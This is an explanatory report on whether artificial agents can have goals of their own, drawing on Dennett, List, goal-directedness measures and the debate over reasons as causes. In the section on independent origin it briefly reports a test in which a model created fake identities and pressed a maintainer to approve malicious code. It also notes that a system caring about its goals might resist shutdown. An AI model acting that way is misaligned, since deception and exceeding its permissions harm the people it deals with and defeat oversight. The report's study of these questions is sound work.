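# Can artificial agents have goals of their own?

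## What would it mean for an artificial agent to have goals of its own?

An artificial agent is a machine or computer program that acts to achieve something, such as getting a car to an address or booking a hotel room. People give these agents their goals, and hardly anyone denies that the agents can pursue them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial agent could also have a goal of its own, and so act for its own purposes rather than merely run a mechanism that someone built for theirs. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, connects the answer with AI ethics, the possible welfare of AI systems and how societies should plan for them.

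*Do AI Agents Have Minds?*, a November 2026 article, proposes a strict test under which a program is an agent only if its goals do not depend on a human. A program that works out its own subgoals can still fail, because a subgoal makes sense only as part of a larger aim. In the article's example, a footballer passes to the wing to get the ball into the penalty area, which helps the team score, and scoring matters because the team is trying to win. Without the match, the pass would have no purpose. Similarly, a program could choose every intermediate step itself and still not be an agent, if the larger aim belongs to a person.

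A reader could accept that subgoals depend on a larger aim, which is true of people's plans as well as programs', without accepting the further claim that the larger aim must need no human behind it. The football example does not obviously support that further claim. Footballers did not invent the aim of winning, other people wrote the rules, and a manager may have chosen the tactics, yet nobody concludes that the players have no goals in the match. One could reply that the players have taken up the aim and care about it, but then "own" no longer means that nobody else supplied the goal. "Need" is also ambiguous. It might mean that no human supplied the aim in the first place, or only that the aim would survive if every human lost interest in it. These conditions are different, because an aim can outlast the people who supplied it, as when parents give a child an ambition that outlives them.

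In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton (2025) describe present AI agents in a way that partly fits the article's picture. The people who operate these agents mostly specify the end goals, and the agents are free to choose subgoals and plans. But Chai and Railton do not define an agent as independent of humans. They list seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust accumulates has enough of these capacities to be an agent in their view, though one with a low profile.

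### Agents, goals and reasons

So part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that they use the word differently from philosophers. Engineers mean a program with goal-directed autonomy and access to tools, while philosophers ask about intentions and whether mental states cause what an agent does. Shea (2025) observes in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that "agency" in AI research often means simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. The legal study *How to Count AIs* (2026) deliberately uses a similarly minimal definition, in which agents behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It does not claim that these agents feel anything when they fail.

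Philosophers have usually required an agent to be able to act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, but allows that there may be simpler kinds of agency in creatures with no beliefs or desires.

In this report, a *goal* is a state of affairs towards which a system directs and adjusts its behaviour. A stone rolling down into a valley has no goal in this sense, because it simply stops if it hits a wall, whereas a system with a goal will tend to compensate for an obstacle if it can. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can set aside once it reaches them, from invariant goals, which it has to maintain at all times, such as a car keeping clear of other cars.

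A *purpose* is what something is for, or what an agent does something for. A kettle has a purpose but no goal. The purpose of a part or device is usually called its *function* when it explains why the thing is there. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood. A *causal mechanism* is an arrangement of parts whose interactions produce a behaviour. We can describe the heart's mechanism without mentioning what the heart or its parts are for.

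In everyday speech, people do not distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. If a rail strike will stop the trains on Friday, the strike is a normative reason to travel on Thursday, even for a traveller who has never heard of it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which someone acts. If the traveller goes on Thursday because the fare is lower, the lower fare is her motivating reason.

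The distinction closest to the football argument is between extrinsic and intrinsic goals. A system has an *extrinsic goal* only because someone outside it assigned the goal or built it in. It has an *intrinsic goal* because of its own organisation or activity, whatever its makers or users want. Shea similarly distinguishes externally imposed purposes from an agent's own purposes. He places current AI systems in the first category and living things in the second, though he does not think an agent must be made of organic material to have purposes of its own.

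*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that has led to higher total reward over time. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go in this way by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that it came up with entirely novel moves and series of moves. Although its designers did not choose those moves, they did choose the games, and therefore what counted as winning.

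A *language-model agent* is a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) running in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. At each turn, a surrounding program gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces the next step, such as a web search. The program then executes that step, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn.

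### Four senses of "own"

Writers who ask whether a machine could have its own goals mean different things by it, and the literature has no settled list of these meanings. This section sorts them into four senses, but the grouping and its labels are provisional.

A goal is a system's own in the sense of *internal guidance* if it is a state in the system that steers the system's behaviour, so that changing the state changes the behaviour. This sense is slightly stricter than the usage in *How to Count AIs*, which concerns only outward behaviour, but it places no condition on how the state arose.

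*Independent origin* means that nobody else set the goal. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this idea to distinguish weak autonomy, the ability to choose one's own means to goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, which would include setting the goals. Subgoals complicate the question of origin. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) recounts a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on a cyber-security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In pursuit of its programmed goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its programmed goal. If that reading is right, a subgoal can have an independent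 origin even when the goal it serves does not, which the football argument says is not enough.

Where an agent's goals came from is also a separate question from who controls them now. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over what it pursues, wherever its goals came from. By that definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose owner wrote its goals would be autonomous if the owner then gave up all authority over them.

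The third sense is *stake*, meaning that success or failure matters to the system. In the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), Matthew Egbert, a computer scientist who models simple living systems, says agency is about "being a system for which events and things matter", and he attributes it even to bacteria. *Desire homuncularism* distinguishes systems by whether they have skin in the game. A system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool, and people could shut it down more safely, whereas a system that really cares about its goals would be more likely to fight for them.

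*Authorship* means that the system can assess, adopt and revise a goal. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a similar capacity distinguishes persons from other agents, because persons have desires about their desires and can want to be moved by one motive rather than another. Accounts of human autonomy often do not separate authorship from origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the autonomous person as someone who lives by motives that she takes as her own and that do not come from manipulation.

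One of these can easily occur without another. A patient under anaesthetic has a stake in the operation, though no state in the patient is steering it. A woman who went into medicine because her parents had decided on it, but who later thinks it over and adopts the ambition as her own, has authorship of a goal that did not originate with her. If a software fault makes a robot cleaner chase patches of sunlight, the robot has a goal that nobody chose, but nothing is at stake for it and it cannot reconsider. Authorship without stake is harder to imagine. We can describe a program that reviews and rewrites its goals while nothing matters to it, but some philosophers would deny that such a program was assessing anything.

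*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a related distinction between a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour and the source of the standards it uses. A feedback controller tracks its distance from a target and corrects itself, but someone else specified the target. In reinforcement learning, the standard also comes from outside, through a reward function that scores outcomes.

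### A thermostat, a bacterium and a trip

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when its sensor reads lower and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The device has a function and, in the thin sense, an extrinsic goal, and its internal setpoint guides its behavior. Nobody seriously claims that it has goals in the other three senses, because a person chose the temperature, a cold room does the thermostat no harm, and it cannot reconsider the setting. Philosophers disagree about whether its internal guidance is enough for it to really have a goal. Some hold that a setpoint is too little, and that describing the thermostat as trying to do something is only a convenient way to talk about a switch.

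The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in short straight runs, and between runs it tumbles to a random new direction. Its receptors in effect compare the concentration of sugar now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the level is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it, and on average the cell drifts towards the sugar. Biologists agree on this mechanism and agree that no person assigned the cell its task. Natural selection shaped the mechanism without a plan, so there is a fair case for independent origin, but none for authorship.

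People disagree about whether the bacterium has internal guidance, because it compares sugar levels and changes how often it tumbles, but nothing in the cell obviously stands for "more sugar" the way a thermostat's setpoint stands for 20 degrees. They disagree more sharply about whether it has a stake in what happens. Egbert says that living organisms have a stake in their own continued existence, so food matters to a cell because it will eventually die without it. Others think that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing. Some on Egbert's side also believe that goals can begin only in living things, which is a further question.

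Suppose a traveller asks a language-model agent to arrange three nights in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros. The agent searches for flights, compares hotels, finds that the cheapest fare has sold out, moves the trip by a day and makes the bookings. It clearly has an extrinsic goal in the thin sense, and weak autonomy, since the traveller chose none of the steps. The request also steers the agent, because replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" would change every search that follows. But the request is text that the program feeds to the model at each turn, and it is debatable whether anything in the model itself works as a goal or whether the model only continues a document in which a goal appears.

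The traveller chose the trip, but the subgoals, such as avoiding a flight that lands after the last train, may have come from the agent alone. Someone who accepts the football argument will give those subgoals no weight, while someone who cares mainly about flexible planning will give them a good deal. As for stake, a botched booking costs the traveller money but, as far as anyone has shown, leaves the agent no worse off. Authorship is less clear. The agent can drop a plan, ask whether the budget could be raised, or decline a request that it classes as harmful. It appears to be assessing its task, but because people trained it, there is disagreement over whose standards it applies.

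### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

The bacterium and the trip agent both act without anyone directing each move, and in ordinary speech both are autonomous. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo found no agreed definition of the word among artificial life researchers. They divided its uses into *behavioural autonomy*, which is acting without step-by-step direction, and *constitutive autonomy*, which is producing and maintaining oneself.

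Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, and machines can have a lot of it. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) counts self-driving cars and the Curiosity spacecraft on Mars among the agents that act autonomously in this sense. Some writers make it part of the definition of an AI agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition, which says that agents pursue goals across many domains "with limited external control". Someone else can still completely control an agent's aim while having limited control over the steps it takes.

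Constitutive autonomy, by contrast, belongs to systems whose own activity keeps them in existence. A cell, for example, replaces its parts as they decay and drift away. Unlike a car, which is still a car when parked, a cell soon stops being a cell if its chemistry stops for good. *OpenLife* (2026), a project that tries to bring this idea to language-model agents, treats life-like autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. Many of the biologists and philosophers it draws on add that such activity can go well or badly for the system itself, and conclude from this that a self-maintaining system has a stake in what happens to it.

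The thermostat has a little behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy. The bacterium has both, and they are hard to separate in a cell, since swimming towards sugar also helps keep the cell alive. The trip agent can do far more without direction than the bacterium can, but it does not maintain itself, since technicians replace the failed disks in its servers and a company pays for the electricity. Froese and colleagues noticed that researchers who focus on behaviour tend to play down the difference between organisms and machines, while those who focus on self-production treat it as absolute. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about how the trip agent works, even if one calls it more autonomous than a bacterium and the other says it has no autonomy at all.

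## Is there more to having a goal than being best explained by one?

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, the trip to Lisbon is really the trip agent's goal if we can reliably predict what the agent will do by treating it as having that goal. He thought there was no deeper fact about whether an agent has a goal.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how most people know that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it wants and what it ought to believe in its position, then expect it to do whatever would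 get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. People who play chess against a computer normally do this. They can't calculate what the transistors will do and have never read the program, but they can expect the machine to take an undefended queen.

Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two opposing views of belief. Realists think that whether somebody has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have caught a virus. Interpretationists think it is more like whether somebody has talent or style. Dennett wanted to keep something of both views. He thought it an objective matter whether the intentional stance works on a given system, but also that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system on which it reliably works.

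Daniel Dennett's best-known illustration, which appears in his book *The intentional stance*, involves a Martian who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of their particles. The Martian and an ordinary person overhear a woman on the phone to her husband, who is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same answer after an enormous calculation and cannot see how the person did it without one. The husband could have taken a different road or stopped at a different shop, and the prediction would still have come true. A Martian who calculated only the route he actually took would miss that nearly all the possible routes lead to the same result.

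Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains why he doesn't regard beliefs and desires as convenient fictions. He takes a picture in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, and has a computer add random errors. If there are only a few errors, saying "alternating tens" and listing the exceptions is a shorter way to describe the picture than listing every dot. For Dennett, the pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it. If the computer flips each dot on the toss of a coin, no shorter description exists, so the pattern no longer exists either.

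"He wants to bring his boss home for dinner" is a very short description of what a great many particles are about to do, and it is usually right. Dennett also compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which engineers use to predict when an object will tip over, even though nobody can find one by cutting the object open. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost is equally well defined but useless for prediction.

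### List's explanatory test

Critics think Dennett makes having a goal depend too much on the interpreter. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Physicists also treat the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

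List proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, the first of which is about having goals. The system must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. List says we should judge whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think so. We need not look for anything beyond the machinery, since people too are made of cells that have no minds.

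On the first condition, List argues that we would often understand an AI system less well if we described only its algorithms. A traveller could read a complete and accurate description of the calculations in the trip agent's network and still not know why the agent moved the trip by a day. The traveller would understand if told that the cheap fare had sold out and the agent was trying to stay under 900 euros. The description of the calculations doesn't make this explanation false, any more than a description of a voter's neurons makes it false that she voted for lower taxes.

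List then argues that explaining an action in this way already assumes alternatives, because the explanation is that the agent had several options, compared them in the light of its goal and took one. On List's account, even a computer running a deterministic program can have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "The agent has a budget of 900 euros and has just found the fare gone" fits a huge number of exact machine states. Each of those states may lead to only one next step, but different states can lead to different steps, so at the level of goals and beliefs more than one thing could happen next.

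As for control, a goal makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted without the goal and, with the goal, would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. In List's example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" is a better explanation of why her arm goes up than any exact state of her brain.

List concludes that AI systems can have free will in this sense, and that it comes in degrees. He leaves open whether any current system has it. He does not think it matters that many systems do nothing until prompted, because a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods and is still an agent.

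### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

"Well explained" is vague, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to put a number on Dennett's idea. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their score is

score = the highest average of Σ [log p(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

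Here *n* is the number of options the system has at a decision, and *p*(choice) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gave to the option the system took. The differences are summed over all the system's decisions and averaged over its actual behaviour. Since a system can pursue a goal badly, MacDermott and colleagues use a family of models, one for each level of success a system could reach. Each model behaves as randomly as it can while still reaching its level, so the only assumptions built into it are the goal and the degree of competence. The score comes from the model that best predicts the system's behaviour.

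Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives its choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The score is therefore 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is log 2, or one bit in base 2. If the mouse moves at random, no model does better than guessing, and the score is 0.

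Suppose instead that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also assigns a probability of 80% to its doing so, and the average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. The score is 0.19, only a little over a quarter of the maximum.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely a system's results are to be accidental, and consistent failure is also unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They also ran small experiments in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. The more random moves they added to the agent's behaviour, the closer its score fell to zero. They then scored agents that perfectly pursued targets of increasing size. The larger the target, the lower the score, because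 reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

### Does the test count thermostats?

A thermostat seems to qualify too easily as having a goal. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder than that, and therefore turns on the heating. Dennett accepts this in a thin sense. In *True Believers* he contrasts the thermostat with a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is, though we would learn nothing new from that description. Describing the thermostat this way is a little more informative, but almost nothing ties its "beliefs" to temperature, since the same mechanism with a different sensor could control the water level in a tank. As engineers give such a device more senses and ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit it, and Dennett thinks there is no particular moment when it begins to have real beliefs.

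List does not count the thermostat as a choice-making agent, because "It switches on below 20 degrees" explains the device at least as well as talk of wanting and choosing, and more simply. He says the same of an ordinary chess computer. He thinks we should attribute free will only where the explanation in terms of agency is clearly better than its rivals. In an earlier draft (List 2024), he required that explanation to be indispensable.

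The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues shows that how well a goal explains behaviour depends on the alternative explanation it is compared with. We can treat the thermostat as choosing between heating and not heating, with the goal of bringing the room closer to 20 degrees. If it always makes the better choice, it scores one bit per choice, like the perfect mouse. Scores for separate decisions add up, so if it chose once a minute it would score 1,440 bits in a day. It scores this well because the measure compares the goal only with chance. The goal has no advantage over the simple mechanical rule, which predicts exactly the same choices.

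So List's comparison is better at excluding thermostats, but it seems to make agency depend on who is doing the explaining. He allows that an AI system might count as an agent if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is "practically infeasible", and an explanation can be feasible for some people and not for others. If engineers found a short mechanical description of the trip agent next year, the trip agent would apparently stop being an agent without having changed. List could reply that the goal would still be what makes the difference to its behavior. Replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" changes the agent's searches in a way that anyone can foresee, while changing one number deep in its network usually does not. But anyone can also foresee what happens when you turn a thermostat's dial, so this reply strengthens the thermostat's case for being an agent as well as the trip agent's.

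### How much depends on the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like the one for the mouse only measures how well somebody's formal model fits the system. Their best argument is that a goal can be described more or less specifically. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. In a simple corridor, all of these goals predict the same movements, so whoever is measuring has to choose one.

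MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. They note that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose, and that any system whose behaviour is not random can get the maximum score if we count its own actions as its goal. So they think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also warn that a system may score low because nobody thought to test for the goal it has.

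But the observer chooses only which goal to test, not how well it fits the mouse's movements. Further trials can also distinguish between goals that one corridor cannot. If someone swaps the cheddar for nuts and the mouse still comes running, it probably wasn't after cheddar in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that there will always be other goals that no trial has yet distinguished. The same is true of people. A commuter running for the 8:15 may never have considered whether she wants that train or any train that gets her in by nine, but it would be strange to conclude that she wasn't trying to catch a train. Dennett accepted that in such cases two interpretations can be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them.

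Another of their examples is less of a problem than it seems. They replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it turns, and point out that random movement then looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole. If every move really leads to the same result, the formula gives every possible mouse a score of zero. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since nothing the mouse does could tell us whether it wanted to end up there. A score of zero would be wrong only if it were supposed to prove that the mouse had no such goal, and MacDermott and colleagues explicitly reject that reading.

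Their case of two mice is harder to answer. If both want the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculations soon become unmanageable, which limits what anyone can measure in a busy environment but does not show that the mice have no goals there.

### Is anything inside the system doing the work?

A system could also behave as if it had a goal without containing anything that works as one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next line. We might predict it very well by supposing that it wanted to be helpful, although it only consults a list. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a machine, because the list would be far too long, and that any real machine that did as well would need a more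 compact internal organisation. That is a reason to expect inner states of some kind, but it leaves open what they are.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine what researchers have found inside language models and ask whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. On the first question, they consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

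Much of their evidence comes from a network called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers edited the internal activity to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match.

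| Theory or condition | What it requires | Main evidence | Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board | Satisfied |
| Causal power | The states affect what the system does | Editing the board changes the moves | Satisfied |
| Ordinary reasoning | The states interact roughly as beliefs do in everyday reasoning | Models form maps of places and dates, but fail some logic puzzles | Satisfied, with mixed results |
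| Structure | Relations between the states mirror relations in the world | After examples of reds, GPT-3 could place blues on a colour scale | Satisfied |
| Selection | A selective process gave the states their function | Training keeps settings that reduce errors | Satisfied |
| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires best explain the behaviour | Agents carry out long plans, but behaviour shifts with the prompt | Open |
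| Representationalism | Inner representations play the right part in producing action | Representations exist, but their role in action is unclear | Open, though easier to settle |

These results bear more on beliefs than on goals. The network's inner map of the Othello board is something like a belief about where the pieces are. The experiment did not test whether the network was trying to win, which it would not need to do to predict legal moves.

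The last two rows matter most for goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe a programming agent as wanting to meet its user's specification, because it breaks the job into parts, runs tests and tries again when a plan fails. But they also point out that the user sets the goal, that the agents they describe start each session with no memory of the last, and that training may have left the agents with a patchwork of competing tendencies. The first objection should not worry a follower of Dennett, because we can predict that the trip agent will look for flights to Lisbon no matter who picked Lisbon. The second would not apply to an agent that keeps its memory between sessions.

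The patchwork is more troubling, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They reply that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the varied behaviour.

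The first reply suits the trip agent well enough, whose goal only has to last until it has made the bookings. The second risks explaining too much, because almost any cooperative answer could count as an attempt to please the user. As the experiment with the larger target area showed, a goal that is easy to satisfy gives little evidence that a system is aiming at it. The second reply would need to rule out some behaviour, which experimenters can check in particular models. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get an answer sooner, because researchers can examine every part of a language model, which they cannot do with a brain.

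### Which goals could be the system's own?

Someone who accepts List's version of the test can conclude that some goals are a system's own in the sense of internal guidance. If a goal makes the difference to what the system does, changing the goal changes the behaviour, as that sense requires. Dennett asks for slightly less, because he accepts any sort of inner state that produces the pattern in the behaviour.

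Neither of them can use the test to establish independent origin, since a goal predicts behaviour equally well whether the system, its maker or its user came up with it. The test can't establish stake either, because two systems that behaved identically would be equally predictable even if only one cared about the outcome. List says that a system could meet all three of his conditions without experiencing anything. Some biologists and philosophers object, for related reasons, that organisms actually have agency, not merely "as if" agency.

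Authorship is a more open question. If the best explanation of an agent's behavior is that it compared two of its goals and gave one up, then by List's reasoning we have evidence that it did. A system that revises its goals could therefore pass the test for authorship, at least in part, although we might still wonder whether the standards it applied were its own. The chess computer could not pass, because supposing that it has reconsidered whether to win doesn't make anything it does easier to explain.

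## Do reasons explain actions by causing them?

The trip agent moved the trip by a day to stay under 900 euros, and on List's account that goal explains the move. Philosophers disagree about what sort of explanation this is. Many think a person's reasons explain her actions by causing them, as a spark explains a fire. Others think that giving a reason means saying what the action was for, and that this is not a claim about causes. The answer affects what we would need to find out about a machine before concluding that it acts for reasons.

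### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) starts from the way people talk about what they are doing. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. A man asked why he is moving his arm up and down may answer that he is pumping water, and if asked why he is pumping, that he is filling the tank of the house. Each answer gives a purpose that the action serves. The question still applies if he answers "No particular reason", but not if he says he had no idea he was doing it, as he might if asked why he was waking the neighbours.

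The question also fails to apply when the only answer is a cause. In Anscombe's example, someone knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He can say what made him do it, and the cause was even something in his mind, but he had no purpose in doing it. Several philosophers of the time went further and concluded that reasons are never causes.

### Davidson's argument

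Donald Davidson argued against that conclusion in a 1963 essay, reprinted as the first chapter of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He agreed that a reason shows what the person saw in the action. Someone who flips a switch may do so because they want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. Davidson called this pair of attitudes the *primary reason*. It explains the action only under some descriptions. Flipping the switch may also alert a prowler outside, but the wish for light explains the action as turning on the light, not as alerting the prowler.

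Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In one of his examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. Each wish would make sense of the poisoning, but the poisoner may have acted on only one of them, and may be mistaken about which. So when we say that he did it *because* he wanted to save Charles pain, we mean more than that he had this wish and thought poison would satisfy it. Davidson's explanation is that this wish caused the action and the other did not.

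He argued that causation was the only available account of the extra element, but he did not claim to have proved that nothing else could supply it. Another account would therefore weaken his argument.

Davidson's opponents had objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting to save someone pain with poisoning him. Davidson accepted that there are no strict laws of that sort, but replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. He also imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law linking events reported on those pages. Davidson thought that some law must cover each case of causation, but that it might use only the terms of physics or neurology. This raises a further worry, the *exclusion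 argument*, that physical causes would then leave reasons with no causal role.

### What does "caused in the right way" add?

Davidson found the best-known difficulty for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and his belief make sense of letting go, and they caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. If someone asked him why he let go, he could only give the same sort of answer as the man who knocked over the cup.

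Philosophers call such a case a *deviant causal chain*. The chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the route the agent had reasoned out, which rules out the gunman's case. It does not obviously rule out the climber's, because people do not normally plan how a wish will get their fingers to move. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how attitudes must cause an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he came to regard the causal theory as giving only necessary conditions for acting intentionally.

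One promising improvement from later defenders of the theory is to require that the person's attitudes guide the movement as well as set it off. Suppose the rope had caught around the climber's wrist. If he had decided to drop the other man, he would have worked the rope free, whereas nerves would only have made his hand go on shaking.

The same thing could happen to the trip agent. Suppose it writes in its record that cancelling the hotel would bring the cost below 900 euros, and a fault in the surrounding program turns that sentence into a command that cancels the booking. The agent's representation of the goal and a means to it caused the cancellation, but the agent had only noted a possibility. If the hotel's website had rejected the command, the fault would not have led the program to try another way.

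So a reason causes an action "in the right way" only if the behaviour would have adjusted to whatever the goal required. Critics reply that this brings purposes back in, because we can tell which adjustments count only if we already know what the agent was trying to do. This objection isn't decisive, because an engineer can describe how a thermostat corrects the temperature without mentioning purposes. But it is much less clear that anyone could describe that way exactly those adjustments that amount to acting for a reason.

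### Explaining an action by its purpose

Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005) and G. F. Schueler's *Reasons and Purposes* (2003) defend a non-causal view. To illustrate the view they oppose, Walden's review of *Teleological Realism* uses the example of Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father. Sehon thinks this everyday "because" only seems to work like the one in an explanation of why a dam burst. On his view, it means that Telemachus went to Sparta *in order to* find his father. We judge whether that is true by asking whether the journey made sense given what Telemachus wanted and believed, without needing a law about sons and journeys.

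According to *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, Sehon judges such an explanation by three considerations. The agent should act in ways suited to achieving the goal, given its situation and what it knows. The goal should be of value to the agent. And these facts should support the right claims about what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

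Schueler puts more weight on deliberation. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad has to judge how much the salary matters compared with living near her parents. He thinks that merely listing her desires and beliefs as causes leaves out that judgement. Neither philosopher means that people always choose well. A gambler who bets his rent on a horse to pay off a debt has a purpose, and we understand the bet by seeing why it looked sensible to him.

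In a passage that Capraru quotes in *Why are people often rational?*, Sehon grants that each piece of goal-directed behaviour has its own physical causal story, but says that physical science will find nothing natural that all the stories share. For instance, a person can call a taxi by waving, whistling or tapping a phone, and these movements have little in common except their purpose. Capraru replies that the stories might have something in common at the level of cognitive science. Similarly, biologists explain adaptation by natural selection, although physics alone will probably never provide a general description of it.

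Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, rejects Sehon's assumption that everyday explanations would be reducible to physical science if they were causal. Stoutland thinks many of them are causal, but in a different sense from the explanations of physical science. If so, Sehon could be right that purposes will never reduce to physics but wrong that reasons are not causes.

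### Can Sehon answer Davidson?

Sehon still has to explain what makes a particular reason the one a person acted on. As Fritts says in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, a non-causal account must connect reasons with what the agent actually does, not only with what she ought to do.

In Capraru's example, Amelie could visit either Carol or Steve in Chicago but travels there only to meet Carol. Sehon can answer by considering what she would have done in other circumstances. If Carol had moved to Boston, Amelie would have bought a ticket to Boston. If Steve had moved there instead, she would still have gone to Chicago. The purpose of her trip was to meet Carol because she would have changed her plans as needed to meet her.

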